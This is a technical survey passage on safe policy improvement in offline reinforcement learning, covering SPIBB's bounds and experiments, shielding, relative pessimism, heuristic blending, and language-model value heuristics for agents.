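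The main theorem says that SPIBB solves the safe policy improvement problem with

ζ = 4V_max/(1−γ) · √( (2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − G

where G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. G is never negative, because the baseline is one of the permitted policies. If G is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

The proof shows that every permitted policy's value in the estimated model differs from its true value by at most half of the first term. Uncertain actions don't break this bound because every permitted policy takes them with the same probabilities as the baseline. The proof can therefore treat the baseline's behaviour on those actions as part of the environment, and the log only needs enough data to estimate where that behaviour leads on average. The estimated gain over the baseline can then be wrong by at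 most the full first term, half from the new policy's value and half from the baseline's. The argument assumes that the baseline collected the log.

### What the experiments support

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid where the agent moves in the intended direction 75 percent of the time. The baseline's value was 0.4, and the optimal value was 0.6. They generated 100,000 logs of each size and also reported the average over the worst 1 percent of runs.

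Unrestricted optimisation beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even when trained on large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained them only once or twice, and the agent exploited errors in the estimates for those actions. SPIBB with N = 20 was safe and came close to optimal on large logs.

The experiment also shows that pessimism about absolute values can do worse than the baseline. One method maximised the policy's value under the least favourable model consistent with the log. Its policy stayed in the centre of the grid, where the log had the most data, and never went to the goal. Another method subtracted a penalty for rare actions. It did very well on average with a penalty coefficient of 0.003, but behaved like unrestricted optimisation at 0.002 and below, and avoided the goal at 0.004 and above. Even at 0.003, some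 runs on small logs were catastrophic.

But the theorem does not explain SPIBB's good results. With N = 20 and δ = 0.1, the first term of ζ is about 126. No policy on this grid can lose more than 0.4 relative to the baseline, so the bound does not rule out any possible loss. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at such thresholds is empirical.

Copying the baseline also works poorly when the baseline is bad. On random problems with 50 states and a baseline only slightly better than random, SPIBB was too cautious when the log was small, and unrestricted optimisation did better. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe in the worst 1 percent of runs.

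The variant in the table has no safety guarantee, yet it was often safer than SPIBB in these tests. Laroche and colleagues explain that a baseline tends to take better-than-average actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worth dropping. When a random policy collected the log instead, SPIBB did slightly better than the variant.

SPIBB also has a neural-network version, built for a simulated helicopter. States almost never repeat there, so this version counts similar states instead of exact matches. On average, standard Q-learning with a neural network produced policies worse than the baseline, while the SPIBB version produced better ones. With thresholds of 8 or more, the SPIBB version also improved on the baseline in the average of the worst 10 percent of runs.

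### Reducing the data requirement

To guarantee a given ζ without relying on an estimated gain, SPIBB needs a threshold four times the N for the simplest method, but only for the state-action pairs where it departs from the baseline. The threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states because of the factor 2^|S|, which allows for actions that can lead to any state.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove this growth by changing the proof, while the agent runs SPIBB as before. In the proof, they replace an action that has many possible next states with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the agent moved to state 1, the second is whether it moved to state 2 given that it did not move to state 1, and so on. Each question has only two outcomes, so the logarithm in the formula becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). A second version of the bound uses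 the beta distribution to get tighter intervals for the yes-or-no probabilities.

The table gives the thresholds from these formulas, in millions of samples per state-action pair, for 4 actions and the same V_max, γ, δ and ζ as before.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Two-outcome bound | Two-outcome bound with beta intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 27 | 22 |

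Wienhöft and colleagues say the saving at around a hundred states is a factor of 10, but the formulas give about 5 or 6. They acknowledge that the requirement is still infeasible in practice, so in their experiments they chose a small threshold for the original bound and computed the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under the new ones. On the grid, SPIBB with the lowest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data.

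*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxes the rule so that the agent can mix the baseline's choice with the greedy one instead of copying the baseline exactly. In the paper's experiments, this was safer and gave better average results than SPIBB with N = 10. However, Wienhöft and colleagues note that the method's guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds.

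Designers often know that the same unknown probability applies in many places, such as a robot's chance of slipping on any square of an icy floor. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the samples from all state-action pairs that share a distribution. If 100 pairs share one and each has three samples, each counts as having 300. The threshold stays the same, but the pairs reach it with a much smaller log.

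They also discard some actions before looking at the data. For each state, they compute the value the agent can secure even if every random outcome is the worst possible one. If an action is worth less than this even when every outcome is the best possible one, no optimal policy takes it. This requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

With N = 200, pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Discarding actions reduced it by up to two orders of magnitude in the two benchmarks where it had any effect. A more exact test for discarding actions was impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single state-action pair and another timed out after twelve.

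Pooling also made the worst runs worse in some benchmarks, because a single wrong estimate now affects many pairs. Engelen and colleagues note that all the observed losses were within the permitted ζ. But ζ was 41.36 in the rock-paper-scissors game, which lasts 20 rounds. If each round is worth at most one point either way, no two policies can differ by more than 40, so staying within that ζ is no evidence of safety. Raising N to 1,000 reduced ζ to 19.09 and made the losses smaller.

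### When the baseline itself is unsafe

SPIBB falls back on the baseline, so it keeps any dangerous habits that the baseline has in rarely visited situations. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, a rule that forbids risky actions. The designer supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and the possible transitions. The method then works as follows:

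1. Use the log to compute an interval for each transition probability.
2. For each action, find the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable probabilities in the intervals and the safest choices afterwards.
3. Forbid the action if this probability is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk.
4. Move the baseline's probability for forbidden actions to the permitted ones in equal shares, and run SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

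The risk limit applies separately in each state and doesn't count risks the agent has already taken, so the total risk over an episode can exceed θ.

The improvement guarantee also now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline rather than the original one. If waiting in the cash-or-wait problem carried a small risk of an accident, the shield might block it. The shielded baseline would then choose to cash and earn 1, and a new policy that also earned 1 would meet the guarantee, even though the original baseline earned close to 9. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that a shield may block actions with high rewards and a small risk.

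In tests, the shield mostly helped, especially with small logs. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times, and the largest benchmark was a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. In Pacman, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs had a higher average than all unshielded runs at every log size. Unsafe states carried a negative reward in all four benchmarks, so avoiding them also increased reward. The experiments used thresholds of 3 or 7 samples, far too low for a meaningful ζ, so again they support the method but not the size of its guarantee.

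### Testing a candidate before adopting it

Another approach lets the agent find a candidate policy by any method. The agent estimates the candidate's gain over the baseline from the log, subtracts a margin for sampling error, and adopts the candidate only if the result is at least 0. If no candidate passes, it keeps the baseline. The new policy can then be worse than the baseline only if the estimate exceeds the true gain by more than the margin, and a larger margin makes this less likely.

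The test also has to account for the search that produced the candidate, because when many policies are compared, some will appear better than the baseline by luck. One solution is to choose a candidate with half of the data and test it on the other half. Another is to raise the margin enough to cover all the candidates at once. Both make real improvements harder to detect.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data both to choose a candidate policy and to test it, and limits how much any one observation can influence the choice. The choice then reveals little about the noise in the data, so a smaller correction is enough. The test can cover several outcomes at once. For example, a company that sends text messages may want to keep more users without raising costs by much. On real data from such an application, the paper reports detecting acceptable policies up to 300 percent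 more often than other methods with the same guarantees, with gains up to 150 percent larger.

These results are for one-step decisions, where an action doesn't affect the next situation. Testing a candidate is much harder when actions do affect what happens next. A common estimate gives more weight to logged episodes that the candidate would have been likely to produce, and these become rare as episodes get longer. If the candidate's action at each step is one the baseline takes half the time, only about one 20-step episode in a million follows the candidate throughout. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data needed by such methods grow exponentially with the horizon. Two of the methods they compared with SPIBB include a different safety test, but no candidate passed it in any of their experiments, so anyone following the test would always have kept the baseline.

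### Relative pessimism

Pessimistic value iteration lower-bounds a policy's value, while relative pessimism lower-bounds the policy's gain over the baseline. The difference matters when both policies depend on the same unknown quantity.

Suppose the baseline waits in the cash-or-wait problem, and we know from the log only that the reward at B is between 0 and 10. Suppose also that A has a third action, "collect", which gives a reward of 0.5 and also leads to B.

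| Action at A | Lowest possible value | Lowest possible gain over waiting |
|---|---|---|
| cash | 1 | −8 |
| wait | 0 | 0 |
| collect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises the lowest possible value chooses to cash, and may lose 8 relative to the baseline. If it maximises the lowest possible gain instead, it chooses to collect, which is 0.5 better than waiting whatever the reward at B is.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proposes choosing the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline, across all models consistent with the log. The baseline's gain over itself is 0 in every model, so the largest worst-case gain is never negative. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. But Laroche and colleagues report that finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can find it efficiently in general.

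*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), or ATAC, formulates relative pessimism as a game between an actor, which chooses a policy π, and a critic, which chooses a function f(s,a) to evaluate it. Let L(π,f) be the value f gives π's action minus the value it gives the logged action, averaged over the logged states and actions. The critic minimises L(π,f) + β·E(π,f), where E is the average squared difference between f and its policy backup, and β sets the weight on keeping the two consistent. The actor chooses the policy with the highest L(π,f) when f is the critic's response to that policy.

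To see why the result is safe, suppose the log follows the baseline's discounted visit distribution and is large enough for these averages to be exact. Suppose also that the baseline is one of the candidate policies, and that the critic's family contains the true action values Q^π of every candidate π.

1. For the baseline, L is 0 for every f, because its actions are the logged ones on average. The actor's best score is therefore at least 0.
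2. Q^π equals its own policy backup, so E(π,Q^π) = 0. Since the critic minimises L + βE, its f satisfies L(π,f) + β·E(π,f) ≤ L(π,Q^π).
3. E is never negative, so L(π,Q^π) ≥ L(π,f) ≥ 0 for the policy the actor chooses.
4. By the performance difference lemma, π's true gain over the baseline is L(π,Q^π)/(1−γ), which is therefore at least 0.

The argument holds for any β ≥ 0. A poorly chosen β may prevent the agent from finding an improvement, but it can't make the policy worse than the baseline under these assumptions. By contrast, the penalty method on the 5 × 5 grid worked well only in a narrow range around 0.003. With a limited log, errors in the averages add to the possible loss.

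However, the critic's f does not provide a guaranteed value. Adding 100 to f everywhere leaves L unchanged, so f can be used to rank policies against the baseline but not to determine their returns. Someone who knows only that the new policy is at least as good as the old one still has to estimate the old policy's value separately.

### Several baselines

Suppose the values of several baseline policies are known exactly, and let m(s) be the largest of these values in state s, as in the method of Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal. Each baseline's value function is improvable, so m is too. The policy that is greedy with respect to the heuristic m therefore earns at least m(s) from every state s, which means it does at least as well as every baseline.

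The greedy policy can do much better than any of the operators. Suppose a process alternates between two stages. In each, the right action gives a reward of 1 and leads to the other stage, and the wrong action gives 0 and ends the process. One operator acts correctly only in the first stage, and the other only in the second. The first operator's values in the two stages are 1 and 0, and the second's are 0 and 1, so m is 1 in both stages. At γ = 0.9, in either stage, the right action has a backup of 1.9 and the wrong one has a backup of 0, so the greedy policy always acts correctly and earns a discounted return of 10.

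If the agent's value estimates are each within e of the true value, the greedy policy can fall short of m by up to 2γe/(1−γ). The proof is the same as for the standard bound, with m in place of V*. At γ = 0.9, errors of 0.1 can leave the greedy policy up to 1.8 below the best baseline. The agent also needs accurate values for each baseline in states that only the others visit, and a log collected with one baseline may contain little data about how another would do from those states.

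## Why learned heuristics often lack the guarantee

The guarantee for the greedy policy requires Th ≥ h in every state, but training usually controls only an average error. Suppose a network's values equal V* in 999 of 1,000 states and are 0.1 too high in the last one. The mean squared error is 0.00001, which most designers would accept. But if the last state has no transition to itself, h exceeds Th there by 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the ε/(1−γ) bound lowers the return we can prove by 10 in every state.

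Accurate heuristics are especially prone to losing the guarantee. V* equals its own optimal backup, so it satisfies the condition with no margin in any state. If training adds small independent errors to V*, as often positive as negative, roughly half of the states will fail the condition. Underestimating a state's value can also cause failures in the states that lead to it, because it lowers their backups.

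### A lost proof is not a bad policy

A policy can still do well without the guarantee. It loses the full 10 only if there is a violation of 0.1 at every step. An agent that passes through the faulty state only once falls short of h by at most 0.1.

Large overestimates are more dangerous because a greedy agent favors actions that lead to them. Yet in a problem with 1,000 states, a single error of 20, the size of the value at the dead end in the detour problem, would add only 0.02 to the mean absolute error.

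Checking the condition only in the states that the policy visits is useful, but it gives no assurance in advance. The one-step gains along an episode add up to the discounted reward minus h at the start, so this check amounts to running the policy and measuring its return.

### How samples can certify a bad heuristic

Without a model, the designer has to check h against sampled backups, and the maximum over actions of these samples tends to overestimate the true largest backup. Suppose a state has two actions, each with a true backup of 0, and each sampled backup is 1 or −1 with equal probability. With one sample per action, the larger sample is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. A heuristic value of 0.5 therefore passes the check with probability 3/4, even though it exceeds the true largest backup of 0.

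The error grows if training uses the same kind of backup. Suppose both actions lead back to the same state, and training repeatedly sets h to the average of the larger of the two sampled backups. Then h = 0.5 + γh, which gives h = 50 at γ = 0.99, while the true value is 0. This h still passes the sampled check three times in four. Its true backup is 49.5, so the violation is 0.5. The guaranteed return is therefore only 50 − 0.5/0.01 = 0, which is what the agent earns.

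One remedy is to pick the action with the highest average in one batch of samples, then compare h with that action's average in a separate batch. The table gives the probability that a heuristic value of 0.1 passes when every action has a true backup of 0 and the samples are again 1 or −1.

| Actions | Samples per action in each batch | Passes with one batch | Passes with separate batches |
|---|---|---|---|
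| 2 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Separate batches remove the advantage that extra actions give to a bad heuristic, but they don't remove the noise. To get a guarantee, the designer also has to subtract a confidence margin from the second batch's average, and that batch must not have been used to train h.

When the discount is close to 1, absorbing the margin requires lowering h by much more than the margin itself. Lowering h by a constant c also lowers the backups by γc, so it creates only (1−γ)c of slack. At γ = 0.99, a heuristic that equals its true backup everywhere must therefore drop by 10 to absorb a margin of 0.1, or by 1 to absorb a margin of 0.01. With 10,000 states and 99 percent confidence in all of them at once, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,800 checking samples per state for a margin of 0.1 and 276,000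 for a margin of 0.01.

In a deterministic environment, a single transition gives an exact backup, so this noise disappears. But in a large problem, the designer can check only some states. If 3,000 states drawn at random all pass, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one state in a thousand fails, weighting states by how often the sampling draws them. The greedy agent doesn't visit states at random, though, and may go straight to the ones that fail.

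### Blending in logged returns

Another approach is to rely less on learned backups. Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics*, adapted HuRL's discount reshaping to logged data. Their method, Heuristic Blending (HUBL), works as follows:

1. For each step of each logged trajectory, compute h, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed.
2. Give each trajectory a weight w between 0 and 1.
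3. Replace each reward r with r + γwh', where h' is the value of h at the next step, and replace the discount γ with γ(1−w).
4. Run an existing offline learning algorithm on the altered log.

The weight w corresponds to 1−λ in HuRL. It can be a constant α or larger for trajectories with higher returns. The rule that did best most often multiplies α by the fraction of trajectories whose average return is no higher than that of the trajectory being weighted. At γ = 0.99, a weight of 0.1 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 9.

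The main theorem covers a version of pessimistic value iteration with a separate value for each state and a constant w. It also assumes that, in every state the log covers, h equals the value of the policy that collected the log. An exact policy value is improvable in those states, so this assumption gives h the property that learned heuristics tend to lack.

Under these assumptions, the bias is at most γw/(1−γ) times the average gap between V* and h along the optimal policy's path. With γ = 0.99, w = 0.1 and a gap of 1 everywhere, this bound is 9.9. For the same case, a lemma in the paper's appendix gives a bias of 0.91 if the log covers the optimal path. If an optimal policy collected the log, the bias is 0.

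In practice, h is the return of a single trajectory, so it depends partly on luck. Suppose a step leads to a lottery that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its true value is 5. With the ranking rule and α = 0.1, h gets a weight of 0.1 on winning trajectories and 0.05 on losing ones. If the learner's estimate is already 5, the blended values are 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. Their average is 5.125, which is above the true value. A constant weight would give an average of exactly 5.

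A test by Geng and colleagues is consistent with this. When they added strong random noise to the actions in a simulated walking task, the ranking rule reduced performance by 4 percent, while a constant weight improved it by 5 percent. They suggest that a constant weight is more robust because it doesn't depend on the heuristic estimates, but a single task is weak evidence.

Geng and colleagues applied HUBL to four offline algorithms: ATAC, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL) and TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the logged actions. They report an average improvement of 9 percent across 27 datasets from simulated robot tasks. The table shows results with the ranking rule on the nine datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data come from that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data come from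 both that policy and an expert. Gains and losses are in points, where 100 is roughly expert performance, and standard deviations are over three seeds.

| Algorithm | Average relative change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | +2% | 7.2 ± 0.3 (Walker2d, medium-replay) | 2.0 ± 4.6 (Walker2d, medium) |
| CQL | +16% | 30.7 ± 5.2 (Hopper, medium-expert) | 0.9 ± 0.7 (HalfCheetah, medium) |
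| IQL | +9% | 31.6 ± 13.4 (Hopper, medium-replay) | 2.9 ± 2.1 (Hopper, medium-expert) |
| TD3+BC | +9% | 41.6 ± 1.1 (Hopper, medium) | 15.5 ± 19.6 (Hopper, medium-expert) |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. TD3+BC did worse with HUBL on four of the nine datasets, including all three from HalfCheetah. A 70 percent gain on one Hopper dataset accounts for most of its average gain, and the other eight average about 1 percent. The 15.5-point loss is large, but it varied so much between seeds that it may be partly due to chance. Another weighting rule more clearly did harm, lowering CQL's score on HalfCheetah medium by 5.1 ± 0.4 points from a base of 51.1.

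The reported gains may also be somewhat too high, because Geng and colleagues chose α for each algorithm using the same average improvement they report. This choice mattered for IQL, where the ranking rule produced no gain at the two smaller values of α and a 9 percent gain at the largest. The evidence that the heuristic itself helped is better. When they lowered the discount without adding the heuristic, the average change fell from +16 to +4 percent for CQL and from +9 to −4 percent for IQL.

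HUBL doesn't replace pessimism. Geng and colleagues also combined it with DDPG, which has no protection against unfamiliar actions. The best weighting rule raised DDPG's average score by 90 percent, but only from 13.4 to about 25. They explain that altering the log changes only the values of logged actions, so the agent may still prefer an action that isn't in the log.

### Heuristics from language models

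A language model can supply values before the agent has any data. In *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (Wu, 2024), the model writes a short program that outputs example states and actions with a Q-value for each. The learner first fits its network to these values, then trains on real transitions with a modified version of TD3. Wu claims that wrong guidance leads only to extra exploration, and that the learner's values still converge to the optimal ones.

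The detour problem shows how large that loss can be. Suppose the language model's estimate is 20 for the detour and 9, the correct value, for waiting. If each failed detour lowers the detour's estimate by 10 percent, the agent takes the detour eight times before waiting looks better, losing 9 each time and 72 in total. If the language model instead underestimates waiting at 0, a purely greedy agent will always cash for 1 and never discover the mistake. An agent that waits at random in 5 percent of episodes takes 20 episodes on average to try waiting once.

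Standard results support Wu's claim about convergence when each state-action pair has its own value. Q-learning then reaches the optimal values from any starting point, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and its step sizes shrink suitably. These results don't extend to neural networks in general. Wu caps the training targets at the largest possible value to prevent divergence, but estimates below the cap can still be too high.

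A second version of the method accepts guidance throughout training by adding the squared difference between the learner's values and the suggested ones to the training loss. The claim then holds only if wrong guidance eventually stops. If a suggested value of 20 for the detour stayed in the loss with the same weight as the real data, the estimate would settle at 10, halfway between 20 and 0. This would still exceed the value of waiting, so the agent would take the detour forever.

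Even where the claim holds, it concerns the end of training and does not guarantee a minimum return before then. To get that guarantee, the designer would have to compare the language model's values with their backups, as with any other heuristic. Wu notes that GPT-4 predicts Q-values less well as the environment becomes more complex, so this check is most needed in complex environments, where it is also hardest to carry out.

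### Choosing among candidate actions

Some language-model agents use values to choose actions at run time. In many software tasks, the agent can't save the environment's state and return to it later, which rules out most forms of tree search. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) instead sample several candidate actions from an existing policy π. A learned model estimates each candidate's value Q^π, the expected reward if the agent takes that action and then follows π. The agent executes the candidate with the highest estimate.

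Choosing the best candidate is safe when the values are exact. The best candidate's value is at least the average over the candidates, and that average equals V^π in expectation. One backup of V^π under the new policy is therefore at least V^π, and the rest follows as in the proof of the basic guarantee.

Learned values weaken this conclusion. If each estimate is within e of the true value, the chosen action may be worth up to 2e less than the best candidate, or 2e less than V^π when the candidates are equally good. These losses can add up over a long task. If the estimates are probabilities of success and each is within one percentage point of the true value, the bound allows the success rate to fall by up to 2 points per turn, or 82 points over 41 turns. The actual loss may be far smaller, but an agent that always takes the highest estimate tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

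The policy improvement theorem in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* assumes exact values too. The paper adds a weaker condition, that the advantage of the new policy's chosen actions, Q^π − V^π, is nonnegative on average over the states that policy visits. This is enough for the new policy to be at least as good as π from the starting distribution. But by the performance difference lemma, that average is 1−γ times the improvement. The condition therefore holds exactly when the new policy is at least as good as π, and testing it is as hard as measuring the improvement directly.

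The paper's experiments use a second, general-purpose language model, rather than learned values, to read the candidates and pick one. The tests cover 89 command-line tasks with four attempts at each, and the table averages results over two such selector models.

| Model that proposes actions | One candidate | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 73.3% solved | 77.9% | 76.7% |
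| Qwen3.6 | 47.5% solved | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Selection improved the success rate in every case, but the agents used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens. The selectors are also stronger models, which solve more than 80 percent of these tasks alone, so some of the gain may come from their greater knowledge. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a learned Q^π would work. The paper suggests studying trained value models at larger scale as future work. It also cites concurrent work by Kang and colleagues, who improved accuracy by training a small model on a stronger model's judgements, but according to the paper it is unclear how well this approach generalises.

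A value model trained on the old policy's episodes may also have little data on the states that the new policy reaches. With a selector, the agents here took 40 to 50 percent fewer turns, and they edited files and ran tests more often. The paper cites Landesberg's 2026 warning that a judge with good overall scores may still be unreliable at ranking candidates from the same state.

### When the problem changes after the check

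A heuristic can pass an exact check and still lose its guarantee in use. The machine example at γ = 0.9 shows three ways this can happen, each breaking the proof at a different point.

A policy that was greedy when it was stored can lose the guarantee if the dynamics change. Let h be the value of never replacing the machine, 3.45 when it is good and 2.00 when it is worn. The greedy policy π replaces worn machines. Suppose the supplier's quality then drops, and 70 percent of the replacements for worn machines are themselves worn. The backed-up value of replacing a worn machine falls to 1.69, below 2.00, so the first line of the proof, T_π h = Th ≥ h, no longer holds for the stored policy. Its value is now 1.77 from a good machine and −0.06 from a worn one.

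The heuristic is still improvable, because keeping a worn machine has a backup of 2.00. An agent that recomputes its backups with the new probabilities will keep the machine and earn at least h. The heuristic would stop being improvable if good machines wore out after every period. The largest backup for a good machine would then be 2.80, and h would be too high whatever the agent did.

Even small changes in transition probabilities matter over a long horizon. If h has a range of 10 and 1 percent of the probability moves to other next states, a backup can fall by 0.099 at γ = 0.99. The return we can prove then falls by up to 9.9.

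**Hidden state.** Suppose a crew can see a machine's condition and always keeps good machines and replaces worn ones, but its log doesn't record the condition. In the log, keeping the machine appears to earn 1 every time, because the crew kept only good ones. An agent that treats all machines as the same state estimates that keeping the machine forever is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. This value passes the check exactly, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and more data of the same kind won't change that. The agent never replaces the machine and, starting with a good one, earns 3.45.

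The estimated backups satisfy the condition and preserve order, so the first two lines of the proof hold for them. The third line fails because repeating these backups gives the value of a machine that never wears out, not the policy's real value. The agent can avoid this by including more information in the state. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* uses the whole history of actions and observations as the state. But long histories rarely repeat, so a designer checking the condition has almost no repeated samples of any one state.

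When the reward function is misspecified, the guarantee applies to the recorded return rather than the real one. Suppose replacing a machine costs 5, but the reward function records a cost of 0.5. If the heuristic is V* for the recorded rewards, every line of the proof still holds, but V^π in the third line is the value of the recorded rewards. The agent replaces worn machines and, starting with a good machine, appears to earn 5.34. Its real return is −8.62, while never replacing the machine would earn 3.45.

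If each recorded reward exceeds the real one by at most Δ, the policy's real value is at least h − Δ/(1−γ). The designer can't determine Δ from transitions logged with the same faulty reward function, and so needs some other measurement of what the rewards should have been.
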